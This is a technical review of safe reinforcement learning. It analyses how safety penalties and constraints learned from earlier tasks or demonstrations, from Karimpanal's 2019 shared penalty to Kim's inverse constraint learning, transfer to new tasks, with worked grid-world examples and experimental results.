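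Such high ratings can make the method less strict, because the softmax function depends exponentially on the differences between ratings. If the collision's rating is 103 for one task and about 2 for the others, the first task gets practically all the weight and the entropy falls to zero. In the next table, the first three tasks are the same as in the example, but the fourth goal is further away.

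| Moves to the fourth goal | Best value in the fourth task | w for the collision | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.21 | 4.9 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 10.6 | 0.01 |
| 9 | −0.01 | 103 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.11 | 9.1 | 0.04 |
| 11 | −0.20 | 4.9 | 0.87 |

When the fourth goal is eight, nine or ten moves away, the score falls below 0.35 and the collision gets no penalty, although it is a bad mistake in all four tasks. The Q-functions contain the right information, so the formula itself causes the missed hazard.

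The grid in the 2019 experiments adds random noise to each move, so its best values don't follow this formula exactly. They still have to pass from positive near a goal to negative far away, and a 21-by-24 grid has room for many cells in between. Karimpanal and colleagues report that most of the actions their rule selected on this grid would have caused collisions. This is good evidence that the rule made few false positives there, but it doesn't show how many collisions the rule missed.

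### How much agreement the rule requires

In the top left corner of the three-by-three room, the rule works as intended. Both moves into a wall have a w of 1.23 for each goal, and their agreement score is also 1.23. Moving right is best for one goal and has a w of 0.33 for the other, which gives a score of 0.16. At t = 0.35, the method penalises the two moves into a wall but not "right" or "down".

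At t = 0.1, it would penalise all four moves. Karimpanal and colleagues used 0.1 for a continuous robot task in Safety Gym and 0.25 for a grid world with water, and Doan and colleagues used 0.1 for grids with lava. These thresholds aren't directly comparable, because the typical size of w depends on each environment's rewards. Karimpanal and colleagues offer a range of 0 to 2 on their own grid as a rough guide, but this is too wide to settle the choice. They note only that a lower threshold selects more actions and may make the prior more conservative.

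An action can score above even 0.35 without every task rating it badly. Suppose a step has a reward of −0.1 and hits nothing. For one of four tasks, it is the best move, so w is 0. For the other three, the best value is 0.5 and the step leads directly away from the goal. The next cell is worth −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.375, so the step has a Q-value of −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.375 = 0.256. That is 0.244 less than the best value, so w is about 0.49. The mean over the four tasks is 0.37, the normalised entropy is 0.99 and the agreement score is about 0.36. The method therefore selects the step, although it is harmless and is the best move for one known task.

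Entropy was supposed to prevent this, but for ratings of ordinary size it barely changes when the tasks disagree. If one task rates an action at 1 and three rate it at 0, the normalised entropy is still 0.91, because the softmax function gives even a task with a rating of zero a substantial weight. The agreement score is then little more than the average rating, which can be high even when the action is best for one of the tasks.

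The rule protects some useful actions from the penalty. With four tasks and t = 0.35, an action that is best for three of them is never penalized, however bad its rating for the fourth. As the fourth rating rises, the mean goes up and the entropy goes down, and the score peaks at about 0.33. But an action that is best for two tasks and rated 1 for the other two scores 0.46, so it is penalized. A rule based on the lowest rating instead of the mean would not penalize any action that is best for a known task. Kim and colleagues later found that averaging also causes problems when each task contributes its own learned constraint.

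The recovered penalty for the harmless step is only −0.1, a tenth of the penalty for a collision, because every task penalized the step by 0.1. Adding this penalty to the reward of a new task would have little effect. But the method uses the prior Q-function to compare an action with the average for its state. If no other action in the cell has a penalty, −0.1 is enough to put the step below average.

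The "penalty" can also be positive. Suppose the same step enters the goal cell of the one task for which it is best. The reward recovered from that task is then 1, while the other three still give −0.1. The weights are 0.17 for that task and 0.28 for each of the others, so the sum is about +0.09. The cap limits only the size of this number, so it stays positive. The agent therefore gets a small reward for entering an old goal, which is task-specific information that the method is meant to leave out.

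### How well the recovered rewards hold up

Recovering a reward from a Q-function is the best-supported part of the construction. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that an optimal Q-function determines the expected reward of every action in every state. Two IRL methods use the same calculation. *UNIQ* (2024), which learns from examples of bad behaviour, describes it as an inverse of the usual update, with exactly one reward for each Q-function. *IQ-Learn* (2021) infers a Q-function from demonstrations and calculates the rewards from it. With ten demonstrations of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the recovered rewards per episode had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for two other imitation methods.

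An imperfect Q-function is one of two things that can make the recovered reward inaccurate. If its values are wrong by up to δ, the reward can be wrong by up to (1 + γ)δ. With γ = 0.95 and errors of 0.05, an ordinary step could appear to have a reward between about −0.2 and 0. Karimpanal and colleagues acknowledge that the equality seldom holds exactly and rely on the learned Q-functions being close to optimal.

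The other source of error is chance. A Q-value averages over everything that might happen after an action, but the method subtracts the value of the one state the agent reached. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0.8 or one worth 0.4. The recovered reward is 0.19 too low after the good outcome and 0.19 too high after the bad one. These errors cancel on average, so Q-learning can smooth them out, but the cap can stop them from cancelling. If the true reward is −1, the recovered rewards are −1.19 and −0.81. The cap raises the first to −1, which makes the average about −0.91.

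### What changes when the known tasks are demonstrations

The steps so far take the Q-functions as given. If IRL has to supply them, the ambiguity of IRL enters the formula for w.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described potential-based shaping, a way of changing a reward without changing the best behaviour in any environment. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number and is zero in states where the episode ends. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a whole episode, these additions cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) explains that the optimal Q-values and the optimal value in state s all fall by Φ(s), so their difference, the advantage, stays the same.

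Demonstrations can't reveal the potential. Skalse and colleagues proved that even complete knowledge of the behaviour determines expected rewards only up to potential-based shaping when the demonstrator chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) traces this result to 2002 work in econometrics. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to more general state and action spaces, where the behaviour also leaves the reward undetermined wherever the optimal policy never goes.

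Shaping doesn't change the advantage, but it does change the best value that the 2019 method divides it by, so w becomes |A / (V − Φ)|. In the example with the wall, if IRL returns rewards shaped by a potential of −3 in every cell except the goal, entering the goal is worth 4, an ordinary step 0.05 and a collision −0.85. The demonstrator would behave the same way under these rewards, and collisions are still the worst moves by the same margin. But the best values are now 3.8, 3.6, 3.5 and 3.4, and the four ratings lie between 0.27 and 0.30. The agreement score falls from 1.76 to 0.29, so at t = 0.35 the wall gets no penalty.

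Much smaller changes can be just as harmful. Suppose IRL gets the first three tasks exactly right but adds a potential of 0.35 to the fourth. The goal reward falls from 1 to 0.65, while the step reward changes only from −0.1 to −0.1175 and the collision reward from −1 to −1.0175. The best value drops from 0.4 to 0.05, and w rises to 20. The entropy collapses, as it did nine moves from the goal, and the agreement score falls almost to zero.

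Shaping can also inflate a penalty. The harmless step that leads away from three of the four goals is again an example. If the potential is 0 in the current cell and −1 in the next one in all four tasks, the best values in the current cell stay the same, so the score is still 0.36 and the method still selects the step. But the recovered reward becomes −0.1 − 0.95 = −1.05, which the cap changes to −1, the same penalty as for a collision.

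Shaping is harmless only when it applies to every move, because otherwise the additions don't cancel. The 2019 method recovers rewards for the selected actions and sets the rewards for all other actions to zero, so part of the potential remains in the penalty.

All this assumes that the demonstrator sometimes takes inferior actions, so that we can infer how bad they are from how often they occur. Skalse and colleagues proved that optimal behaviour is consistent with any reward that keeps the same actions optimal, so a perfect demonstrator's behaviour doesn't determine even the advantages. For example, a reward of 1 for entering the goal, 0.05 for every other optimal move and −0.95 for everything else explains any perfect demonstrator on the grid. Every best value is then 1, and every inferior action has a w of 1, whether it hits a wall or just takes a longer way round. The harmless step gets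 an agreement score of 0.72 and a penalty of −0.84, compared with −0.95 for a collision, so the method can no longer distinguish dangerous actions from merely inefficient ones.

### Ways to fix the missing values

Econometricians remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward for one action in each state. Kang calls this an anchor action and gives the example of replacing the engine in a model of bus maintenance. The ratio between the probabilities of two actions gives the difference between their Q-values. Because the anchor's reward is known, we can write an equation for the value of each state and then calculate the other rewards. For instance, if a robot can wait in place with a reward of 0, the value of a state is −log(probability of waiting) / (1 − γ). If a demonstrator waits 1% of the time in a state and γ = 0.95, that state has a value of about 92, in units set by how random the demonstrator's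 choices are.

Whether this helps depends on where the anchor's reward comes from. If someone has measured that reward, the best values are the actual ones. Kang describes the assumption as a normalisation, and any convention works for explaining behaviour. But w depends on the convention, so arbitrarily setting the reward for waiting to zero would determine which walls get a penalty.

Another response is to use only what demonstrations reveal. In *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) study policies that generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. They show that these policies can rank the actions within a state correctly but leave comparisons between states ambiguous. When they use the result as a reward for further learning, they subtract a baseline for each state, so only the relative preferences between actions remain.

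The 2019 method could do something similar by leaving out a division. Karimpanal and colleagues first define undesirability as the size of the advantage, then divide it by the best value. Without the division, the four ratings of the wall would be 1.04, 1.03, 1.025 and 1.02, whatever the potentials, and they wouldn't become huge nine moves from a goal. But the tasks' rewards would have to be on the same scale, since multiplying one task's rewards by ten would multiply its ratings by ten. Dividing by the best value removes this dependence on scale from the ratings, but not from the penalty. If all the rewards were ten times larger, the recovered reward would be −10 for a collision and −1 for an ordinary step, and the cap would set both to −1. The potential would also still affect the recovered rewards.

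Recent IRL methods try to estimate the missing values instead. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also derive the reward from a Q-function. They learn from demonstrations how the Q-value changes with the action, add a step to estimate an offset for each state, and then subtract the discounted value of the next state to obtain the reward. They favour offsets that keep the implied rewards small and make the value zero in states where the episode ends. Leaving out the offset made the results worse on mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand with a pen and a block-pushing task.

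Averaged over six tasks, the rewards that Chen and colleagues recovered had a correlation of 0.77 with the true rewards, compared with 0.69 for the best of eight other methods. The study recovered rewards for single tasks and did not derive a shared penalty from them. Correlation is also less sensitive to errors than the 2019 formula. Adding the same amount to every recovered reward leaves the correlation unchanged, but it shifts the best values and therefore every w.

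## 2019–2026: how shared penalties changed exploration in new tasks

An agent can add a shared penalty to the reward of a new task, or it can use the penalty only to decide which actions to try. Karimpanal and colleagues took the second approach with the penalty they had built from actions rated badly in the known tasks. The choice matters most when the penalty is wrong, because a mistake in the reward lasts as long as the agent uses that reward.

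### Blocking exploratory actions

When the agent is about to take an exploratory action, it compares that action's prior Q-value with the average over all actions in that state. If the value is below average, then with probability ρ the agent drops the action and draws others at random until one is average or better. Karimpanal and colleagues set ρ to 0.95 rather than 1 because Q-learning is only sure to find the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The rule doesn't apply to greedy actions, those with the highest estimated value in the new task.

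Suppose the agent is in the middle of the left side of the three-by-three room and the goal is in the middle of the right side. The penalty is −1 for hitting the wall on the left, which is correct, and −0.5 for moving into the centre cell, which is a false positive. The average over the four moves is −0.375, so the rule blocks both. An agent exploring at random would normally try the centre on a quarter of its visits to this cell. With the rule, it does so once in 80 visits. Those attempts still earn the true reward, so the agent eventually learns that the centre route is worth 0.85 and the detour 0.57. From then on, it goes through the centre whenever it acts greedily.

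If the agent instead adds the penalty to the reward, the centre route is worth only 0.35. The agent then settles on the detour, and more training doesn't correct the mistake.

Penalties in the reward can also stop exploration. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on four small islands where stepping into the water brought a heavy penalty and ended the episode. They used DQN, a form of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network. After its early failures, the agent gave low values to actions everywhere, even far from the water, and ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start. A second agent, which also received its distance from the nearest water, explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

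The blocking rule has a different weakness. It protects only during exploration. A trained agent follows its Q-function for the new task, so if the task's reward doesn't penalise broken plates, the agent may well break them. This problem didn't arise on the 2019 grid, where every task gave a reward of −1 for a collision. The prior only had to keep the agent from having to collide to learn about that penalty.

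Because the rule compares an action with an average, its result also depends on the other actions in the state. If the false penalty on the centre cell were −0.3, the average would be −0.325 and the rule would allow the move, which would be an improvement. But the rule can allow real hazards for the same reason. With a penalty of −0.3, it blocks a step into a puddle if the other three moves are harmless and allows it if one of them hits a wall.

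### How much the rule should help

Karimpanal and colleagues also calculated how much the rule reduces unsafe exploration. As before, U of the |A| actions in a state are unsafe, and an epsilon-greedy agent explores one of them with probability εU/|A|. Let C, the correctness of the prior, be the proportion of unsafe actions that it identifies. With the rule, the probability has two parts:

- With probability 1 − ρ, the agent ignores the prior and explores as before. This contributes (1 − ρ)εU/|A|.
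- With probability ρ, the agent draws from the |A| − U actions that should remain, but the prior has missed a fraction 1 − C of the unsafe ones. This contributes ρεU(1 − C)/(|A| − U).

Adding the two parts and dividing by εU/|A| gives the factor by which the rule multiplies the probability of an unsafe exploratory action:

1 − ρ + ρ|A|(1 − C)/(|A| − U) = 1 − ρ(|A|C − U)/(|A| − U)

With four actions, one of them unsafe, C = 0.9 and ρ = 0.95, the factor is about 0.18, so the share of exploratory actions that are unsafe falls from 25% to 4.4%. With a perfect prior, the factor is 1 − ρ, or 0.05, regardless of how many actions are unsafe.

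The formula is approximate. If the prior misses the one unsafe action and makes no other mistakes, the agent draws from four actions instead of three, which lowers the factor in the example to 0.15. At C = 0, the prior identifies no unsafe actions, so if it also has no false positives, it blocks nothing and should leave the risk unchanged. The formula instead gives a factor of 1.32.

False positives can raise the risk because they leave fewer safe actions to draw from, although Karimpanal and colleagues wrote that false positives would only slow learning. If the prior in the example wrongly excludes two of the three safe actions, a missed hazard is one of the two actions left, and the factor rises to 0.24.

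A more serious limitation is that the theorem defines an action as unsafe if its value under the optimal prior Q-function is below the state's average, which is the same test the rule applies. C therefore measures how closely the learned prior matches the ideal one, not how well either matches real harm. If the penalty misses a collision, as it can when a known goal is about nine moves away, that collision counts as safe under the theorem. If the penalty covers 70% of the real collisions and the learned prior identifies 90% of those, the agent recognises 63% of collisions, and the factor is 0.52 rather than 0.18.

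### Fewer collisions on grids and in Safety Gym

Karimpanal and colleagues tested the rule in three environments. In each, they solved several tasks, built a prior from them and then trained an agent on a new task.

| Environment | Known tasks | Trials | Episodes | Most steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21-by-24 grid with walls | 4 | 10 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Island Navigation, with water to avoid | 4 | 15 | 2,000 | 100 |
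| Safety Gym, with 12 hazards | 3 | 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

On the grid, each episode began in a random cell, and ε started at 1 and fell over time. Adding the prior to either ordinary Q-learning or an algorithm that reuses policies from earlier tasks made the agent collide less often and collect more reward from the first episodes onwards. A rival method that starts from a known safe policy did slightly better at the very beginning but hardly improved over the next 2,000 episodes.

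These counts exclude the collisions from learning the four known tasks. Suppose each task causes 1,000 collisions when learned from scratch, and the prior prevents 80% of those in a new task. Over the four known tasks and one new one, the total falls by only 16%, from 5,000 to 4,200. With twenty new tasks, it falls from 24,000 to 8,000. The method is therefore most useful for an agent that will face many tasks in the same place, or when the known tasks can be learned in a simulator.

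The prior also needs examples of collisions, which recorded steps from the known tasks could supply. But if a tabular agent trains the prior only while learning the new task, the rule can't prevent the first collision with each stretch of wall.

Island Navigation is a small grid world in which the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. The agent used a neural network that took a matrix describing the whole island as input. With the prior, it earned more reward and stepped into the water less often than agents using DQN and two other standard algorithms.

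Safety Gym has continuous actions, so the agent can't calculate an exact average over all of them and instead applied the rule to 100 randomly drawn actions. The agent had learned the known tasks with DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. The prior increased the return and reduced collisions. PPO-Lagrangian, a constrained version of PPO, was much safer still but learned the task poorly. Karimpanal and colleagues pointed out that, unlike their method, PPO-Lagrangian receives the cost function.

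That advantage is less clear than it sounds. In the usual version of this task, the reward measures progress towards the goal, and a separate cost records contact with hazards. Q-functions trained on that reward alone would contain no information about how bad a hazard is. The known tasks can teach the agent to avoid hazards only if their rewards penalise contact with them, so someone still has to specify the harm, but in the reward instead of in a cost function. Karimpanal and colleagues don't describe the reward they used.

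The rule was also active for only a small part of the 1,000 episodes of Safety Gym training. Its probability was proportional to a factor that started at 1 and shrank by 5% after every episode, falling below one half after 14 episodes and below 1% after 90. Any later benefit had to come from what the agent had learned early in training. With three trials, it is also hard to tell a modest improvement from luck.

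In another experiment, Karimpanal and colleagues altered the 21-by-24 grid to test whether an old prior was still useful. They added or removed obstacles in three versions, and in a fourth they moved most obstacles two cells up and two to the right. They trained a new prior for each version, starting either from the old prior or from nothing. Starting from the old prior gave much smaller initial errors in the first three versions. In the fourth, it gave slightly larger initial errors than starting from nothing, because the old penalties no longer matched the obstacles' positions.

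This experiment measured how far the prior's estimates were from their training targets. It shows that an old prior can be a good starting point for learning a new one, but because it didn't count collisions, it doesn't show that the old prior is safe to rely on in the meantime. In the fourth version, an agent using the old prior would avoid many open cells and get no warning about many walls. Later work on learned constraints has tested the effects of changed dynamics more directly.

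Karimpanal and colleagues also tried the reverse of a shared penalty. They added a cell to the grid that gave a reward of 0.2 in every task, and scored each action by how much better it was than the worst one. The resulting prior led agents to that cell. However, agents have to follow such a prior closely to benefit from it, which leaves less room to try other actions, so the researchers considered it more practical to use priors for avoiding bad actions.

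### Lava mazes where the agent stayed near the start

The rule did much worse where rewards are sparse. Doan and colleagues tested it in three mazes from MiniGrid, a collection of small simulated environments. Each maze is nine cells wide, including its outer walls, and the agent has to cross one, two or three strips of lava. It starts in the top left corner and can turn left or right or move forward. It gets a reward for reaching the bottom right corner and nothing for any other step. Stepping into lava ends the episode.

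The agent with the 2019 prior earned zero reward in all three mazes. It rarely touched the lava, but a map of its visits in the second maze shows that it stayed near the starting cell. Ordinary DQN agents could solve the mazes, but they hit the lava far more often and earned less as the number of crossings increased.

Doan and colleagues traced the failure to the comparison with the average, because some action nearly always falls below the average, whether or not it is dangerous. Suppose a neural network gives values of 0 for turning left, −0.01 for turning right and −0.03 for moving forward in an empty part of the maze. These differences could just be network errors, but they put "forward" below the average. A randomly exploring agent then moves forward once in 60 actions instead of once in 3. The shortest route to the goal has 12 forward moves. If the rule made forward moves this rare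 in every cell, those 12 would take 720 actions on average, even if the agent always faced the right way.

Exploring under the rule was easier in the 2019 grid than in the lava mazes. In a table, all the prior values for a state can be exactly zero, and then the rule blocks nothing. Each ordinary move in the grid also had a reward of −0.1. If the agent's table for the new task starts at zero, moves it has already made soon have lower estimates than moves it hasn't tried, so its greedy choices, which the rule doesn't block, take it to new places. In the lava mazes, the agent got no reward, positive or negative, until it reached the goal, so its greedy choices didn't favor untried moves.

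The lava test also departed from the 2019 method of Karimpanal's team, which assumed that only the reward changes between tasks. Doan and colleagues built the prior from four different mazes, two with lava and two with ordinary walls in its place. Some of the unnecessary blocking may therefore have come from a poor penalty rather than from the comparison with the average.

They solved this by checking whether the current state is dangerous before applying the rule. They call a state safe if it isn't a violation and no single action can lead to one. A neural network compresses the image of the maze into 50 numbers. Training brings these encodings closer together for images with the same safety label and pushes them apart for images with different labels.

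While learning the new task, the agent stores compressed versions of up to 100 states from which a step went badly. At every step, it compares the current state with ten of these. If the average distance is below a threshold, the agent applies the blocking rule. Otherwise, it can take any action.

With this check, the agent reached the goal and earned more reward than all the other methods in the mazes with one and three crossings. It had more violations than the agent with the original rule, but far fewer than agents without protection. The original rule's low count is unimpressive because an agent that stays near the start has little chance of stepping into lava. The results for two and three crossings varied widely, and Doan and colleagues used only three random seeds.

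The check requires someone to label which states are violations, which the original method was designed to avoid. The agent also adds dangerous states to its store only as it encounters them. A simpler remedy might be to block only actions with a prior value below a fixed cut-off, such as −0.5. Small errors in the network would then have no effect in a safe corridor, but the right cut-off would depend on the size of the penalties, which differs between environments.

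### Transferring more than a penalty

Several newer methods transfer a different kind of safety knowledge to a new task. They rely on a cost signal that indicates when harm has occurred, and they don't look for what several tasks have in common. Their advantage is that they don't compare every action with an average.

Mani and colleagues transfer an estimate of how close each state is to danger. A neural network learns this estimate from the agent's recent experience, which includes runs under many policies. For each state, it gives the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 4 steps, in 5 to 8 steps, and so on up to 80. The agent receives these probabilities as extra inputs. The method doesn't block actions or change the reward, so the agent has to learn how to use them.

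In the transfer experiment, the agent first learned to press buttons in Safety Gym, then to reach goals among hazards. Keeping the estimates from the first task fixed helped it learn faster and meet the cost limit sooner than CPO, a standard constrained algorithm. But an agent that learned the estimates from scratch on the new task performed better in the end, because the hazards were distributed differently in the two tasks. Fine-tuning the old estimates led to similar final performance to learning from scratch, and the agent met the cost limit sooner.

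The reduction in harm was fairly small even without transfer. On the goal task, adding the estimates to CPO raised the final return from 6.25 to 11.63, but the cost per 100 steps over all of training fell only from 1.61 to 1.49. The estimates can also miss distant dangers. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in a hazard. A state at the start of the track counts as safe because the hazard is many steps away, even though the agent can no longer avoid it.

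A second approach transfers a complete policy that is cautious but not very good at the task. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent try new actions as long as it can still fall back on this policy without exceeding its cost limit. At each step, the agent adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. If the total is below the limit, it takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the cautious policy.

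For example, suppose there is no discounting, the limit is 10, and the agent has already incurred a cost of 6. It can take an action with an estimated future cost of 3 but not one with an estimate of 5. In a safe part of the environment, all actions may pass this test, whereas the 2019 rule nearly always blocks at least one action there.

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof assumes that the dynamics are smooth, that the agent's model of them has reliable error bounds, and that the cautious policy is safe under every model consistent with the initial data. The last assumption is demanding because it requires having such a policy before the agent starts. They trained theirs in simulators or on recorded data.

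They also tested the method on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car ended up with roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and met the cost limit throughout training.

Another of their experiments tested the cautious policy's roles in safety and guidance separately. The agent had to reach a goal with half the radius of the one used to train that policy. When the agent started from the policy and also used it as a fallback, it learned the new task within 200 episodes. When it used the policy only as a fallback and learned everything else from scratch, it failed to learn the task in that time. When it started from the policy but used a hand-written braking routine as its fallback, it met the cost limit but learned more slowly. A shared penalty is more like the fallback alone, since it steers the agent away from danger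 but not toward the goal, which is a serious limitation in a maze where the only reward is at the far end.

In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated car learns to change lanes on a highway, and a teacher takes over after a dangerous moment. The teacher is a policy trained in a simpler highway environment, where it earned reward for moving but not for changing lanes. The cost starts to rise when the gap to nearby vehicles falls below 1.2 seconds, which is 24 metres at 20 metres per second. At that speed, a gap of 12 metres has a cost of 0.5.

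Once the cost of a step exceeds a threshold, the teacher drives until the end of the episode. The threshold rises when interventions become rare, so the student gradually gets more control. Because the teacher reacts to a cost that has already occurred, it can't prevent the first close approach in an episode. Huang and colleagues' theorem only limits how far the return of the combined driver can differ from the teacher's, and they don't claim a formal safety guarantee.

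| Policy in medium traffic | Reward | Cost | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 30.37 | 0.25 | 1% |
| Student before training | 16.29 | 1.96 | 75% |
| Student after training | 47.34 | 0.11 | 1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian after training | 42.54 | 0.68 | 5% |

The trained student's crash rate was 75% lower than PPO-Lagrangian's, averaged over light, medium and heavy traffic. The advantage was smaller with traffic recorded on a real highway, where the student crashed in 9% of episodes and PPO-Lagrangian in 15%. These figures are for the finished policies, but the training curves show that the student also had lower costs and fewer crashes while learning.

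Huang and colleagues let the teacher take over, but they also reward the student for choosing actions that the teacher would favour and give less weight to teacher actions that the student would be unlikely to take. When they removed these additions and used a fixed form of intervention, the trained student crashed in 34% to 39% of test episodes, far more often than PPO-Lagrangian, which had no teacher. Protection during training can therefore leave an agent unprepared to drive on its own.

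The benefits of transfer also vary from task to task. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, tests whether earlier training helps agents on its hardest tasks. Practising on progressively harder versions improved performance in tasks with a simulated walker and a humanoid, but transferring safety knowledge helped only with the walker. Agents trained directly on the hardest walker task were too cautious and left much of their permitted cost unused, while agents with transferred safety knowledge made better use of it.

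## 2023: learning one constraint from the demonstrations of all tasks

The 2019 penalty works only if the rewards of the known tasks already punish the harm. Kim and colleagues remove this requirement with an approach they call inverse constraint learning (ICL). They need only a reward for each task's goal, such as clean dishes, and demonstrations by someone who also followed an unwritten rule. They then train an agent on the same reward without the rule. Anything that the agent does for reward but the demonstrator avoids is probably forbidden.

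Chou and colleagues had already compared demonstrations with behaviour that had higher reward, which they found by moving at random through the space of possible paths. Such a search is impractical for a walking robot with about 30 state variables and episodes of 1,000 steps. Kim and colleagues search with reinforcement learning instead, so they can use any standard training algorithm and represent the constraint with a neural network.

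### Training under a candidate constraint

The method's inner loop trains a policy under a given constraint. Here J(π, f) is the expected undiscounted total of f over an episode of T steps under policy π. Given a reward r, a candidate constraint c and a limit d, the algorithm starts with a penalty weight of λ = 0 and trains a policy π to maximise J(π, r − λc). It then adjusts λ by the usual rule for constrained algorithms, adding η(J(π, c) − d) without letting λ fall below zero, and trains again.

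In the three-by-three room with a slippery centre cell, the agent prefers the detour once λ exceeds 0.28. With η = 0.1 and a limit of zero, it crosses the slippery cell in the first three rounds, while λ is 0, 0.1 and 0.2. In the fourth round λ reaches 0.3, and the agent takes the detour from then on. The algorithm outputs a policy chosen uniformly at random from all rounds, so the agent still crosses the slippery cell 30% of the time after ten rounds and 3% of the time after 100.

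This plain update can make λ swing back and forth, and the policy can violate the constraint during the swings. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues reduced the swings with an update that also responds to the size of the current excess and how fast it is changing.

### Choosing the constraint for one task

The outer loop is a game with two players. One chooses a policy that earns a high reward within the current constraint. The other chooses a constraint on which the policy does as badly as possible compared with the demonstrator. In round i, the first player trains a policy πᵢ under the constraint cᵢ, with the limit set to the demonstrator's own expected cost, J(π_E, cᵢ). The second player then picks the next constraint from a set F of candidates:

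cᵢ₊₁ = the c in F that maximises (1/T) Σⱼ [J(πⱼ, c) − J(π_E, c)] − R(c)

The sum runs over all policies so far, and the term R(c) keeps the chosen constraint from changing sharply between rounds. At the end, the algorithm returns the constraint that performs best on validation data.

In the earlier example of the room with four columns, a constraint gives each cell a cost between 0 and 1. The person goes from the left end of the middle row to the right end by way of the top row. In the first round, all costs are zero and the agent takes the direct route, so the next constraint puts a cost on the two middle cells that only the agent entered. The agent then has to go round by the top or bottom route, which are equally long. If it tries the bottom one, the algorithm puts a cost on the bottom row too.

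Kim and colleagues proved that this procedure produces a good policy for the demonstrated task. Let c* be the true constraint, which must be among the candidates, and let ε̄ be the average regret. This is how much further apart, per step, the best fixed constraint would have put the agent and the demonstrator than the constraints actually chosen. At least one of the constraints leads to a policy π with

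J(π, c*) − J(π_E, c*) ≤ ε̄T and J(π, r) ≥ J(π_E, r)

The agent thus earns at least as much as the demonstrator and causes at most ε̄T more harm. If the average regret is 0.01 and an episode has 1,000 steps, the extra harm is at most 10. Standard algorithms for choosing c make the average regret shrink towards zero over many rounds.

The claim about reward holds because the demonstrator's policy always meets a limit set to its own cost, so the best policy within that limit earns at least as much reward. The claim about safety is proved by contradiction. If the trained policies often broke the true constraint c*, choosing c* in every round would have revealed a large gap in cost between agent and demonstrator. The constraints actually chosen show no such gap, because every policy met its limit. The regret would therefore be large, which contradicts the assumption that it is small.

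This argument does not require the demonstrator to be good at the task, whereas the methods of Chou and colleagues need a demonstrator that is optimal or within a known bound of optimal.

But the theorem also holds for a constraint that forbids everything except the demonstrated route. Under that constraint the agent copies the demonstrator, so it is exactly as safe and earns the same reward. The algorithm also tends toward such a constraint. Training methods commonly reward an agent for keeping its actions somewhat random, so it sometimes visits every state it can reach. Penalizing any state the demonstrator never visited then widens the gap between the agent and the demonstrator. As with Scobee and Sastry's most likely prohibitions, the method ends up forbidding whatever nobody did, including things a new task may require.

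### One constraint for several policies

Kim and colleagues therefore use demonstrations from K tasks with different rewards r₁, …, r_K and the same dynamics. The game becomes

max over c, min over π₁, …, π_K, max over λ₁, …, λ_K of Σₖ [J(π_E,k, rₖ − λₖc) − J(πₖ, rₖ − λₖc)]

Here π_E,k is the demonstrator's policy for task k. Each task has its own policy and penalty weight, but all tasks share the constraint c. The separate weights are also the paper's answer to an impossibility result by Lindner and colleagues about using one reward function for all tasks.

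The algorithm first discards every candidate constraint under which some demonstrator has a positive expected cost. In each round, it trains one policy per task with a cost limit of zero. It then chooses the constraint with the largest gap in expected cost between agents and demonstrators, averaged over all tasks and all rounds so far.

In the second task in the room with four columns, the person walked straight down through one of the two suspect cells. If costs can't be negative, every cell on a demonstrated path must have a cost of zero, so the second demonstration removes the cost of this cell and of the bottom cell in the second column. The other suspect cell keeps its cost, since the agent in the first task would otherwise still cut through it.

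The other three cells in the bottom row can still end up forbidden, because the agent in the first task may try a route through them and neither demonstrator went there. The integer program of Chou and colleagues left these cells undecided, but ICL gives every cell a cost. Only another task whose demonstrator travels along the bottom row would correct the mistake.

### How many tasks are enough

Kim and colleagues give two conditions, one of them geometric, under which the learned constraint also works for new rewards. A policy's occupancy measure, ρ, lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, as shares that sum to 1. The policy's average cost per step is the inner product ⟨ρ, c*⟩, which is the sum of each share times the cost of that action in that state. With a limit of zero, the safe policies are those with ⟨ρ, c*⟩ ≤ 0, so their occupancy measures lie on one side of a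 flat boundary perpendicular to c*.

To find the boundary, the result requires |S||A| distinct expert policies that lie on it, as many as c* has entries, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Each policy must be optimal for its task and use all the cost it is permitted, with the constraint preventing a higher reward. None may be a mixture of the others or lie at the edge of the set of possible policies. According to the lemma, c* is then the only nonzero solution, up to scale, of the equations ⟨ρᵢ − ρᵢ₊₁, c⟩ = 0.

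This means 36 expert policies for the three-by-three room and 400 for a 10-by-10 maze with four directions. The condition about the edge is also hard to meet, because a policy lies at the edge if it never takes some available action. This rules out, for example, an expert who never walks into a wall.

The lemma is also slightly too strong. The entries of every ρ sum to 1, so the entries of each difference sum to 0, and a constraint with the same cost everywhere also solves all the equations. Requiring ⟨ρᵢ, c⟩ = 0 for every expert rules out that solution. Even then, potential-based shaping can move costs between steps without changing any policy's total. This is harmless as long as the dynamics and starting states stay the same.

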